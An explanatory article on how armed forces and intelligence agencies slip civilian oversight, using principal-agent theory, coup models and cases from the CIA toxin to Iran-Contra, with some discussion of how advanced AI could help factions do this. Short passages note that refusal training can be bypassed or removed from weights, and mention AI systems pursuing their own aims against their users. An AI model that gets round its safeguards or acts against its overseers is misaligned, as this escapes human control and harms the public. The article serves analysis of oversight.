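# How military units and intelligence agencies could use advanced AI to act beyond civilian control

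## What is civilian control, and what counts as acting beyond it?

Civilian control is the rule that political leaders with lawful authority, rather than officers or agency staff, decide whether and how a state uses its force and its secret powers. Democracies depend on it because the bodies that defend a country also have the means to overpower its government. Most failures are much smaller than a coup. In 1975 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a storeroom, five years after President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of such poisons. According to testimony in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate inquiry, a branch chief had decided on his own to keep the toxin and told no superior. However, *Time* magazine reported that the chemist in charge denied ever receiving an order to destroy it.

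Advanced AI could make it easier for a command, unit or agency to act on its own, because it can take over work that has until now needed many people, any of whom might object, refuse or tell someone.

The word "civilian" can mislead when applied to intelligence services, because civilian control depends on who holds the lawful power to decide. Most CIA staff are civilians, but none of them may overrule a president. By the same test, an officer who refuses an unlawful order stays within civilian control, since no political leader has the authority to give one.

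### Who exercises it

In a democracy, several institutions share responsibility for civilian control. A president or prime minister makes the most serious decisions about the use of force. Ministers and the civil servants under them run the defence and intelligence departments. Legislatures approve funding, pass laws and question officials in committee. Courts rule on whether operations were lawful, and in many countries a judge must approve some kinds of surveillance in advance. Inspectors, such as the inspectors general inside US departments, audit programmes and investigate complaints. *The Armed Forces Officer* (Swain and Pierce, 2017) points out that the drafters of the US Constitution gave all the key military powers to civilians in the legislative, executive and judicial branches.

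Sharing control of the military between the president and Congress can weaken it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1956) argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* that the Constitution obstructs civilian control in the twentieth century. The historian Richard Kohn (2002) gives an example in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States*. An officer confided to Kohn that he had been posted to Capitol Hill to persuade Congress to restore a billion dollars that civilian leaders at the Pentagon had cut from his service's budget request. The officer had escaped the secretary of defense's control, but it is hard to say that he had escaped civilian control altogether, because Congress has every right to decide the budget.

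Giving orders is only part of control. The political scientist Risa Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, observes that open disobedience is rare in democratic armed forces. She describes control as a process of oversight, in which elected leaders and their staffs question plans, follow operations and know enough to notice when something is wrong. She thinks very few democracies have fully developed that process. Kohn likewise writes that "civilian control is not a fact but a process". The toxin case fits this description, since William Colby, then CIA director, told the senators that controls seemed to have existed and that nobody had applied them.

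In China, by contrast, the People's Liberation Army answers to the Chinese Communist Party. The party's leader normally chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. A state commission of the same name also exists, but in practice it has the same members, and party doctrine rejects the idea that the army should belong to the state. A Chinese unit that acted on its own would therefore be escaping the control of the party leadership. In principle the army owes that leadership strict obedience, but no independent court or freely elected legislature checks how the leaders use it.

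### Huntington, Janowitz and the professional officer

Feaver (1996) argues in *The Civil-Military Problematique* that the underlying problem is that a country wants armed forces strong enough to do anything its civilians ask, but subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. Two American scholars gave the answers that most later writers start from.

Huntington set out his model of civilian control, which he called objective control, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Politicians decide when to use force and for what purpose, and leave officers to plan and run the operations. He thought that officers with their own profession to look after would become experts in the "management of violence", keep out of politics and obey whoever lawfully governs. He called the alternative subjective control, which means making the military resemble society. Kasurak's *Huntington in Canada*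 (2020) describes Canada as a country where subjective control won, although its armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz sought civilian control through closer ties between the armed forces and society in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), an idea that the Australian Army Research Centre summarises as convergence theory. He also hoped that modern armies would become what he called a constabulary force, which would always be ready to act, use as little force as possible, and aim at workable international relations more than at victory. An officer in such a force has to think about politics all the time, which Huntington wanted officers to avoid.

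Huntington's scheme has had far more influence on how American officers learn their role, and it has drawn more criticism. The British political scientist Samuel Finer, in *The Man on Horseback* (1962), pointed to the German and Japanese officer corps, which were highly professional yet intervened in politics. Professional officers may come to feel that they serve the state rather than the government of the day, or that they alone can judge what forces the country needs. Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between military and political matters. Her example is General Stanley McChrystal, who pressed for more troops in Afghanistan in 2009. Ten years later he said that the war was the civilian leaders' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the soldiers.

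The choice of an AI system can also easily look like a technical matter, and so fall on the officers' side of Huntington's line. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Brooks expects AI to widen the gap between what officers and their civilian overseers know, because political appointees will need technical training before they can challenge a technical argument. Feaver noticed that Huntington and Janowitz, despite their disagreement, both rely on the professionalism of officers. That professionalism only helps where the work still involves officers who have it.

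### From persuasion to takeover

Because armies have organisation, prestige and most of a country's weapons, Finer thought the real puzzle was why they do not take power more often. He divided military intervention into four levels. At the level of influence, officers try to persuade the government through reason or emotion, which is legitimate and consistent with civilian control. At the level of pressure, or blackmail, they threaten some sanction if they do not get their way. At the level of displacement, they replace one set of civilian politicians with a more compliant one. At the most complete level, supplantment, they replace civilian government with military rule.

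The boundaries between these categories are less clear than their names suggest. In 1914 nearly sixty British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland declared that they would accept dismissal rather than move against opponents of Irish home rule in Ulster. Finer counted this as effective pressure on the government, but conceded that, legally, the officers may have done nothing unconstitutional. In Burma, the army may have forced a transfer of power that looked lawful. In September 1958 Prime Minister U Nu announced that he had invited General Ne Win to form a government, and arranged for parliament to install the general legally. Finer thought this account "most unlikely to be anything but a minimal part of the truth", since the home minister had believed days earlier that the army was preparing a coup. Ne Win handed power back two years later, then took it by force in March 1962.

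In Finer's theory, how far officers go depends on how strongly the public is attached to its civilian institutions. He found that in countries with well-rooted institutions, violent attempts were rare, brief and unsuccessful, and officers who wanted something worked behind the scenes. The lower end of his scale therefore deserves most of the attention in established democracies, but it lacks detail. Finer's levels measure what armed forces do to a government, so they don't cover an official who leaves the government in place but quietly acts on his own, as the CIA's branch chief did.

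Kohn describes how US military officers can frame the options so that only one looks sensible, leak to the press, or carry out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. The table runs from this kind of conduct up to Finer's higher levels.

| Departure | Example |
|---|---|
| Slow compliance | In the 1980s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, tried to slow President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, according to Kohn. |
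| Withholding information | Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set up a personal channel to his Soviet counterpart, apparently without his civilian superiors' knowledge. |
| Stretching an authorisation | In October 1950 General Douglas MacArthur sent US troops towards the Chinese border, where his instructions allowed only South Korean ones, and cited a looser message from the secretary of defense. |
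| Running an unauthorised operation | In 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to seize Manchuria without Tokyo's approval. |
| Blackmailing a government | Field-Marshal Bernard Montgomery wrote that he got the army's leaders to agree to resign together if the British cabinet set national service below 18 months; the minister concerned denied it. |
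| Displacing a government | In 1923 General Miguel Primo de Rivera took power in Spain, in part to suppress a parliamentary inquiry into the army's disaster in Morocco. |

Slow compliance is the hardest to judge. President Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which kept its shape however long he punched it. Any large organisation can be like that, even if nobody in it means to defy anyone. Motive is not much help in judging these cases either, since Crowe wanted his channel to prevent a misunderstanding that might lead to war. A more useful test is whether the people entitled to approve an action knew of it and approved it. If they did not, the operation was unauthorised, however good the reasons for it. Even this test can fail, because a leader may approve something with a nod and disown it afterwards.

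### A faction, a leader or the machine itself

The danger is that a faction inside the state, such as a command, a unit or part of an agency, pursues its own aims and escapes the control of those it answers to. People easily confuse this with two other dangers.

One is the self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers, often with military help. Here the soldiers may be fully obedient to a leader who is violating the constitution. A self-coup can turn within weeks into a takeover by a faction. On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza of Pakistan abrogated the constitution, dissolved the assemblies and put General Ayub Khan in charge of martial law. On 28 October Mirza resigned and handed all powers to the general. That is the official version, but Finer records that others in Pakistan thought Ayub Khan had been pressing for the takeover and Mirza had been reluctant.

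A faction and a usurping president both need people to carry out their orders, and both depend on everyone else staying quiet or finding out too late. Evidence about one is therefore often evidence about the other. But a remedy for one can help the other. If only the president could unlock a powerful AI system, for example, it would be harder for a rogue agency to use but easier for a rogue president.

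The other danger is an AI system that pursues its own aims against everyone, including its users. Researchers call this misalignment or loss of control, among other names. When a faction uses AI, the system does what its users ask, and the fault lies with them. Making AI systems obedient reduces the risk of a machine acting alone, but a faction would also want a perfectly obedient system.

### Some AI terms

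A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can translate an intercepted call, write software and draft an order. Most frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and other data to produce fitting responses to what users type. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. A frontier model may be unremarkable a year later.

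An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program for running code. It takes a step, uses the result to choose the next one, and repeats this until the task is finished. It may work for hours on a single instruction without further input from the user. Several agents can divide a job among themselves. The term does not mean a secret agent, or the "agent" of political theory, who carries out a task for someone else, the principal.

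Model weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model, copy it or train it further. Many companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and give customers access over a network, so the company can keep records of use and end a customer's access. The developer can do neither with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer may also be unable to see how an agency uses a model on the agency's own closed network, whatever the contract allows.

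Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Developers give the model examples of good refusals, or have people or other models grade its answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. This doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. Clever wording sometimes gets around the training, someone with the weights can often remove it, and a developer can change what the model refuses for different customers. A model also has only the text and files it receives, and these may not show whether the officer giving the instruction has a minister's approval.

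## Why do armed forces and agencies sometimes escape the people they answer to?

Political leaders cannot command fleets or run spies themselves, so they delegate the work to people who know far more about it. Economists developed principal-agent theory in the 1960s to study cases like this, in which a principal relies on an agent whose work it cannot fully observe. A car owner, for example, can't tell whether the brakes need replacing, and the mechanic earns more if they do.

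*Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2003) applies principal-agent theory to the US armed forces, with civilian leaders as the principal and the military as the agent. Feaver describes an agent as "working" when it diligently does what civilians want and "shirking" when it does anything else. A general who energetically fights a larger war than the president ordered is therefore shirking, and so is one who exaggerates a threat to win a bigger budget. Civilians want to remain in charge as well as be protected from enemies, so officers can shirk even while winning a war if they weaken civilian authority in the process.

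### Monitoring, obedience and punishment

Feaver treats the relationship as a game in which civilians move first, by choosing how closely to monitor the military. Monitoring takes time, money and expert staff, and Owens (2003) notes in *Civilian Rumsfeld* that the more of these it requires, the less intrusive it is likely to be. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's model suits African states, lists methods civilians can use, including careful selection of officers, reports from outsiders such as journalists and think tanks, regular audits and, most intrusively, taking a task away from the military.

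The military then decides whether to work or shirk. Officers weigh what they would gain by shirking against the likelihood that civilians will find out and punish them. The gain depends on how far their wishes differ from those of their civilian leaders, and there is none if they want exactly the same things. Feaver assumes that officers care about policy (they dislike risking lives needlessly and prefer to fight with overwhelming force), their honour, and being free to run their own affairs.

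Finally, civilians decide whether to punish any shirking they discover. Earlier writers on principals and agents assumed that punishment was automatic. Feaver did not, because punishing people who control a country's weapons is risky and has sometimes set off a coup. Civilians can cut budgets, monitor more closely, force officers to retire at a lower rank, send them before a military court or simply rebuke them. Officers consider whether they are likely to be punished before they decide how to behave, so a leader known for avoiding confrontation is already in a weak position.

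A simplified version of the military's decision is that the agent obeys when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from disobeying

Suppose an intelligence unit would gain 10 from an unauthorised operation and face a penalty of 50 if caught. The unit obeys only if the chance of detection is above 20%, because 20% of 50 is 10. If leaders might not impose the penalty, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion. This calculation is a simplification, not Feaver's own formula, and leaves out factors such as the cost of monitoring.

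| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment after detection | Expected penalty | Unit's choice when the gain is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders monitor and punish | 30% | 100% | 15 | Obeys |
| Detection falls | 10% | 100% | 5 | Disobeys |
| Will to punish falls | 30% | 50% | 7.5 | Disobeys |
| Leaders respond with closer monitoring | 60% | 50% | 15 | Obeys |
| Leaders see everything but rarely punish | 100% | 10% | 5 | Disobeys |

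Closer monitoring can make up for leaders being less willing to punish, but only up to a point. If leaders punish one case in five or fewer, even perfect detection will not deter this unit. Leaders can also reduce the unit's gain by staffing it with people who share more of their aims. If the gain falls to 5, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter it.

Feaver used his model to explain US civil-military relations since the start of the Cold War. According to Owens, he found that civilians and officers wanted very different things during the Cold War, but that the military mostly did what civilians wanted. Monitoring was fairly easy, and President Harry Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur, a popular hero, had taught officers to expect punishment if they disobeyed. In the 1990s the two sides disagreed even more, and President Bill Clinton's uneasy relations with the armed forces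 made punishment unlikely. Leaks and foot-dragging increased even though civilians monitored the military intrusively.

This looks like the last row of the table. But Owens also writes that there was practically no civilian oversight of the military under Clinton, which is hard to reconcile with intrusive monitoring. Nobody can directly measure how much punishment officers expect, so a historian who already knows how they behaved can often find a level of expected punishment that fits their behavior.

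The decision to punish is the least understood part of the model. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two cases in which they see little doubt that officers were insubordinate: MacArthur's conduct in Korea and General Colin Powell's part in defeating Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell served out his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both presidents knew what was happening, so better monitoring would have made little difference.

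### What gives the agent an advantage

Civilians often know much less than Truman and Clinton did, partly because they lack expertise. Bland (1999), in *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations*, observes that senior officers and defence officials have a monopoly on technical and operational knowledge, and that they also have to interpret the government's policies to carry them out. An instruction to "scale back" a programme, for example, leaves many decisions to the people who run it.

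Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, describes how officers can use this freedom. She draws on Jeffrey Donnithorne's distinction between advising on a policy and carrying it out. Officers who lose the argument while advising have reason to prefer instructions that are vague, delayed, short-lived and hard to enforce, because these leave them room to go on much as before. If they win, they have reason to want precise and binding instructions, even though these reduce their own freedom.

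Secrecy also gives armed forces and agencies an advantage over the people they answer to. Governments classify information to keep it from enemies, but Harnly points out that classification also creates barriers between the military and its civilian leaders. Distance can have the same effect, since a minister in the capital can't see what happens on a battlefield. Even in peacetime, leaders must judge an army's readiness from exercises and weapons purchases, and units may do just enough to pass.

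Economists call it moral hazard when an agent behaves differently because the principal can't see what it is doing. Adverse selection is the related problem of choosing an agent without being able to verify its abilities or intentions, which a president faces when choosing a top commander. Feaver thinks it at least plausible that the personality that succeeds in battle is hard to control.

Officers also draw up the options that leaders choose from. General Martin Dempsey, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the usual method in a 2015 interview that Brooks quotes. Planners start from a clear objective, prepare a high-risk, a medium-risk and a low-risk course of action, and pick the middle one. Whoever designs the two extremes has a lot of influence over the result. Dempsey added that elected officials work in the opposite order, asking what the military can do before they settle on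 an objective, so some of the friction comes from an honest difference in method.

Brooks is more critical of McChrystal and the other commanders who argued for more troops in Afghanistan in 2009. Accounts of that year's strategy review suggest that they played down the political obstacles to their preferred plan and showed little interest in alternatives. Many people also thought the commanders had constrained President Barack Obama by appealing to Congress and the press, a perception that seemed to dismay the commanders. None of this was open disobedience, and Obama still had the final decision, but leaders have little real choice when they see only one workable option.

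Technology can reduce the agent's advantage. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, compared limited uses of force from different technological eras and argued that new monitoring technology had strengthened civilians' position relative to the military. A president who can follow a raid as it happens depends less on the commander's report. It is less clear that such technology helps leaders who don't know that an operation exists.

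### Inspection and complaint

Scholars disagree about how much the agent's advantage matters in practice. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one group that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Another group points to how much oversight legislatures conduct and assumes it is enough to prevent this. Whether oversight works depends largely on where the overseers get their information.

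In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight, police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, legislators regularly look for problems on their own initiative, for instance through audits, reports and hearings. In a fire-alarm system, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens, companies and interest groups object to what an agency does, and they step in when someone objects.

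McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was sensible to prefer complaints to inspections, in reply to critics who said it neglected its duty by carrying out so few inspections. Inspectors spend much of their time on programmes that are working properly, whereas people with a grievance find problems using their own time and money and bring them to legislators, who can take the credit for fixing them.

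A complaint achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much more about the rules that constrain agencies than about why individual legislators decide to intervene. Every member of a committee benefits from good oversight, but each has a reason to leave the work to the others. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But Selin also sees oversight as partly symbolic, so the number of hearings is a poor guide to how much control Congress has.

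Secrecy makes oversight that relies on complaints much weaker. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows about it and can write to a member of Congress, but someone will probably never find out that an intelligence agency intercepted their calls. Employees who know may be breaking the law if they tell a journalist, and their official complaints may end up with the managers who approved the operation. A legislator who receives a classified complaint may not be allowed to discuss it with most colleagues or ask an outside expert whether it makes sense.

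Feaver lists journalists, think tanks, conscripts and rival services among those who might raise the alarm about the armed forces. Journalists and think tanks usually have no access to classified programmes, and a small intelligence unit has no conscripts. Officers in a rival service are more likely to raise the alarm, because some have security clearances and a motive to report what they learn.

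In the worked example, suppose routine inspection has a 10% chance of discovering the unauthorised operation, and complaints have a separate 15% chance. Together they give a 23.5% chance of detection, just enough to deter the unit. If secrecy rules out complaints, the chance falls to 10% and the unit goes ahead.

Overseers therefore have to rely more on inspection when a body is secret, but secrecy also hampers inspectors, who can't ask for the files of a programme they have never heard of. Even historians struggle to find out how much inspection took place. *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004), a conference paper on congressional oversight of the CIA under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower, draws on previously unpublished papers of dead legislators in archives around the country.

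### The guardianship dilemma

Officers who overthrow a government need not fear punishment, because no one is left in office to carry it out. This leads to the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Owens traces the problem to Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates wants the city's guardians to be like good guard dogs, dangerous to enemies and gentle to friends.

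A ruler can keep the army weak and risk defeat, or strengthen it and risk a coup. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that foreign threats do not necessarily make coups more likely, even though they force rulers to build stronger armies, because a general who seizes power also inherits the old ruler's enemies. They accept that armies can be dangerous, and cite an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

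Their mathematical model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to hand over. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, which has a cost, c. After that, whoever controls the government faces a threat of size T. A loyal general who defeats the threat receives a benefit, b, from the existing order. A general who has taken power and defeats the threat receives 1. A general who fails in the coup or against the threat receives nothing.

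Let s be the general's strength, meaning skill multiplied by resources. The chance of defeating the ruler's guards is s/(s + 1), and the chance of defeating the threat is s/(s + T). The general stays loyal when:

b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

The left side is the expected value of loyalty, and the right side is that of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25 and c = 0.3. With those values, a general of strength 4 has an 80% chance of winning a coup. If T is 1, loyalty is worth 0.2 and a coup is worth 0.34, so the general rebels. If T is 4, the general has an even chance of surviving the threat. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.1, so the general stays loyal, and the larger threat has made the same army safer for the ruler.

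A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup. The ruler can give the general all the strength needed against the large threat, but has to hold some back against the small one. With the level of skill used in the graphs, the best strength against the small threat, allowing for its cost, would be 3, but a general that strong would rebel. The ruler therefore stops at about 2.2, which reduces the chance of defeating the threat from 75% to 69%.

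The danger of a coup returns when only the general knows how large the threat is. A ruler who expects a large threat will arm the general heavily, and the general will rebel if the threat is small. A ruler who expects a small threat will keep the army weak enough to stay loyal, but if the threat is large, an army of strength 2.2 has only a 35% chance of defeating it, compared with 50% for an army of strength 4. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats causes the dilemma, not the threats themselves. This makes the agent's information advantage more serious, since leaders rely on officers and intelligence agencies to tell them how much danger the country is in.

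These results depend on several assumptions:

- The general must face the same threat after a coup as the ruler did before it. A general who could make a deal with the enemy would have less reason to stay loyal. So would one who could stand aside during an uprising and keep command under the new government.
- Military resources are equally useful in a war and in a coup. McMahon and Slantchev concede that submarines and fighter jets may be of little use in a coup.
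- The ruler can see how competent the general is, and can adjust the army's resources precisely without running out of money.
- The general can act without having to recruit other plotters or keep them quiet. McMahon and Slantchev leave this out deliberately, and say that theirs is not a general model of coups.
- The game ends once someone has faced the threat. It therefore leaves out the position of a ruler whose army has just won a war and has no enemy left to worry about.

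The evidence from real coups is mixed. McMahon and Slantchev cite two statistical studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises, as their model predicts, but other explanations fit equally well. An army at war has fewer opportunities to plot, for example. They also mention the March 2012 coup in Mali to show that new rulers inherit old enemies, but the Malian army took power in the middle of a rebellion, when, according to the model, a coup should have been unlikely.

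They also challenge the common belief that rulers choose loyal but incompetent generals. In their model, a ruler does better by appointing the most competent general available and limiting that general's resources. They traced 27 of Saddam Hussein's senior commanders after Iraq's war with Iran and found that 19 had kept their posts or been promoted. The fate of another four is unknown, and evidence from one dictatorship isn't enough to settle the question.

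### Norms and divided civilians

Many officers obey orders they dislike even when they could probably get away with ignoring them. Feaver's model can account for this, because he counts honour among the things officers want. In the worked example, suppose the members of the unit would lose self-respect worth 6 by disobeying. Their gain falls from 10 to 4, and they obey once the chance of detection is above 8%. But an analyst who can give honour any value can explain any behaviour, and the incentives then explain very little.

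Feaver's model also relies on a more basic norm. He wrote that civilians can punish the military only if it is willing to accept punishment, and he thought the theory would probably need major changes to work in countries where coups are a real danger. *Agency Theory* offers a more optimistic view, arguing that regional organisations can impose penalties when a government is too weak to do so. It cites the African Union's action against Mauritania's membership after a coup in 2005, but notes that this did not reverse the coup.

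Feaver has since put more emphasis on norms. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judges that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice" when he criticized Huntington and Janowitz in 1996. He thinks thirty years of American experience have shown how much norms matter and how much strain officers feel under the rule that civilians have the right to be wrong.

But professional norms do not always favour obedience. Huntington wrote that professional standards could justify disobedience if a politician gave a militarily absurd order on a purely military matter. Brooks reports that in the late 1990s, 28% of veterans who had served at high levels thought it appropriate for an officer to resign over an "unwise" order. By 2013 the figure was 63%, and 23% thought an officer should resist such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. Retired officers' answers to a hypothetical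 question are weak evidence of what serving officers would do, and Hooker, in *Soldiers of the State*, considers much of the academic criticism of the US military overwrought. Still, the figures suggest that many people who have absorbed the military's norms do not accept that civilians have the right to be wrong.

Norms also differ within the armed forces. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds culture to Feaver's model and argues that each of the four US services it examines interprets unclear policies according to its own traditions. Even a conscientious officer may lack clear guidance. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) examines the legal confusion that arises when a commander disobeys an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate civil liberties at home. The duty to obey then conflicts with the duty to respect citizens' rights, and knowing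 the chances of detection and punishment does not help an officer decide which should prevail.

Another objection is that civilians often disagree about what they want. Feaver knew this, but treated the government as a single principal to keep his model simple. The political scientist Deborah Avant instead treated the president and Congress as two principals who may disagree. Most scholars expect such disagreement to give the military more freedom, because officers can side with whichever branch is closer to their view.

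Harnly, herself an air force officer, tested this expectation on three disputes and found that it did not reliably hold. From 2013 to 2016 the US Air Force wanted to retire the A-10, an attack aircraft, with the Obama administration's support, but Congress refused. From 2017 to 2019 the Air Force wanted to keep control of space operations. Congress at first resisted a separate Space Force, but the president pressed for one and Congress eventually agreed. In both cases the civilians were divided and the Air Force still lost. Her third case was the early-1990s repeal of the ban on women flying in combat. She also found that the Air Force sometimes wanted less freedom in carrying out a policy.

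Three cases involving one service can't show how often divided civilians lose control, especially since Harnly picked two of them because they seemed to contradict the usual view. The cases were also public disputes, in which both branches knew what the Air Force was doing. An intelligence agency may be able to tell one branch about an operation and hide it from the other. If the president approves an operation that Congress would object to, Congress is unlikely to detect it, and the agency is unlikely to be punished because it has the president's protection.

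## What have military units and agencies done in the past without authority?

Some operations were clearly unauthorised because nobody entitled to approve them knew about them. In others, a leader had hinted at approval, given it privately or agreed afterwards, and people still dispute whether anyone acted without authority. Six well-documented cases from four countries range from the clearest to the most disputed.

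### The CIA's shellfish toxin

From 1952 to 1970 the CIA ran a secret programme with the US Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It cost about $3 million and produced poisons, dart guns and suicide devices. CIA director William Colby told the Church Committee that he knew of only one operation in which anyone had carried the programme's shellfish toxin. In that operation, Gary Powers had some hidden in a silver dollar when he flew a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960, but did not use it.

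On 14 February 1970 Nixon ordered the destruction of all toxins except those needed for defensive research. Two days later Nathan Gordon, chief of the CIA's Chemistry Branch, drafted a memorandum to the agency's director, Richard Helms. Gordon wrote that the CIA's toxins were not on Fort Detrick's inventory, and he suggested moving the stock to a private research centre in Baltimore if Helms wanted to keep it. The deputy director who was meant to send the memorandum never signed it, and Helms said he never saw it.

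Gordon kept the toxin anyway, because it was so hard to make that he thought destroying it was senseless. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the committee, said the 11 grams could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it. The toxin was very easy to hide because only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the Fort Detrick work, they wrote little down, and few people entered the vault where it was kept, which measured about 8 by 10 feet.

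Helms and his deputy both recalled clear instructions to destroy the stock, but Gordon told the Church Committee that he had never heard of them. Senator Walter Mondale complained that two investigations had not found a written order. Without one, it is uncertain whether Gordon disobeyed the instructions or never received them.

The toxin came to light in 1975 because Colby had repeatedly told his staff to report anything questionable in the agency's past. His evidence is unclear about who responded. He credits an officer with no direct part in the project at one point and the retired branch chief at another. Either way, the lead came from inside the CIA, which then searched its storerooms and informed the White House and Congress.

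### A Canadian command in the pandemic

Gordon at least knew of the president's order. In April 2020 senior Canadian officers started an operation without thinking that they needed anyone's permission.

On 8 April, the Canadian Joint Operations Command launched an "information operation" aimed at the Canadian public, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2021), a strongly partisan outlet. Two weeks earlier, the Canadian armed forces had assigned 24,000 people to help the government with COVID-19. The command said the operation was needed to head off civil disobedience and reinforce the government's messages about the pandemic.

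Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general, investigated the operation for the armed forces. The *Ottawa Citizen* obtained his report under Canada's access to information law and described it in *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques*. The plan relied on methods similar to those used in the war in Afghanistan. The armed forces had acknowledged that their policies on such operations were meant for use against adversaries and had limited application at home. Gosselin found that the commanders still saw no need to ask higher authorities for approval.

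General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, verbally ordered an end to the campaign the same month, but some of the activities continued for another six months, until he put the order in writing. The *Citizen* made the operation public in July 2020. In November the newspaper revealed a related plan for a military organisation that would use propaganda to influence Canadians. A spokesperson for the defence minister at first denied the story, but Vance closed the group concerned three days later (Boudreau, 2022, *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021*).

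Gosselin thought a lack of structured rules may have contributed, according to Vice's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy Op Report*. Feaver's theory relies on the threat of punishment, which does little to deter officers who do not realise they are doing anything wrong.

### Project Coast

South Africa's armed forces began a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981. They described it as defensive, apart from some work on crowd-control agents. Dr Wouter Basson ran it as project officer, and front companies did the work to hide its link to the military.

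At one of these companies, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, the head of military research drew up a list that included anthrax in cigarettes, botulinum in milk and the poison paraoxon in whisky. He said in an affidavit that he wrote it when Basson asked him to provide toxins to a group of people. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, South Africa's official inquiry into apartheid-era crimes, concluded in its *Special Investigation into Project Coast* that the items were clearly murder weapons. Another company, Delta G Scientific, produced about a tonne of ecstasy and set out to make a tonne of methaqualone, a sedative sold on the street as mandrax. Witnesses said the drugs were for crowd control, but Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, could not establish their real purpose.

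A committee that included the chief of the defence force and the surgeon general was responsible for supervising Basson, but once the companies were running it met about once a year to approve the budget. The surgeon general, Daniel Knobel, admitted that he did not understand the technical side of a programme that cost tens or even hundreds of millions of rands. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission called this gross negligence. It also found that everyone depended on Basson, because nobody else understood the programme as a whole.

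Ignorance only partly excuses the committee. It knew about and supported the large-scale production of mandrax and ecstasy, and it authorised Basson's trips to Croatia to buy another 500 kilograms of methaqualone. The Commission could not decide whether Basson's superiors had lost control of the programme or were complicit in its crimes.

Political leaders had even less oversight of the project. Gould and Folb attribute this partly to a 1973 decision to abolish the post of defence secretary, a civilian who had to approve all military purchases. They also describe informal networks of generals who bypassed the chain of command. President F. W. de Klerk ordered in March 1991 that the project make no lethal chemical agents. In January 1993 the military supposedly dumped its drugs and chemical agents in the sea, yet Delta G made a final delivery of ecstasy to Basson the following month.

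People who investigated the armed forces could come under surveillance themselves. In 1992 De Klerk asked General Pierre Steyn to look into allegations that covert units were stirring up political violence. Someone broke into Steyn's house and stole his computer, and people watched him from a car permanently parked outside. When Steyn challenged General Kat Liebenberg about the surveillance, Liebenberg answered, "I can watch anyone I want".

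A government fraud office began to examine Project Coast's finances in 1992, and journalists found out that the programme existed. Most of the details emerged only after January 1997, when police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy and investigators found trunks of project documents at an associate's home. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings in 1998. The state then prosecuted Basson, and a judge acquitted him on every charge in April 2002. The commission recommended a judicial inquiry into questions that neither the hearings nor the trial had answered, including what happened to the drugs.

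### Iran-Contra

In October 1984 the US Congress banned military aid to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Reagan still wanted to keep the contras alive "body and soul". Members of the National Security Council staff, who work for the president in the White House, organised supplies for them despite the ban. The best known was Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, who worked under the national security adviser, John Poindexter.

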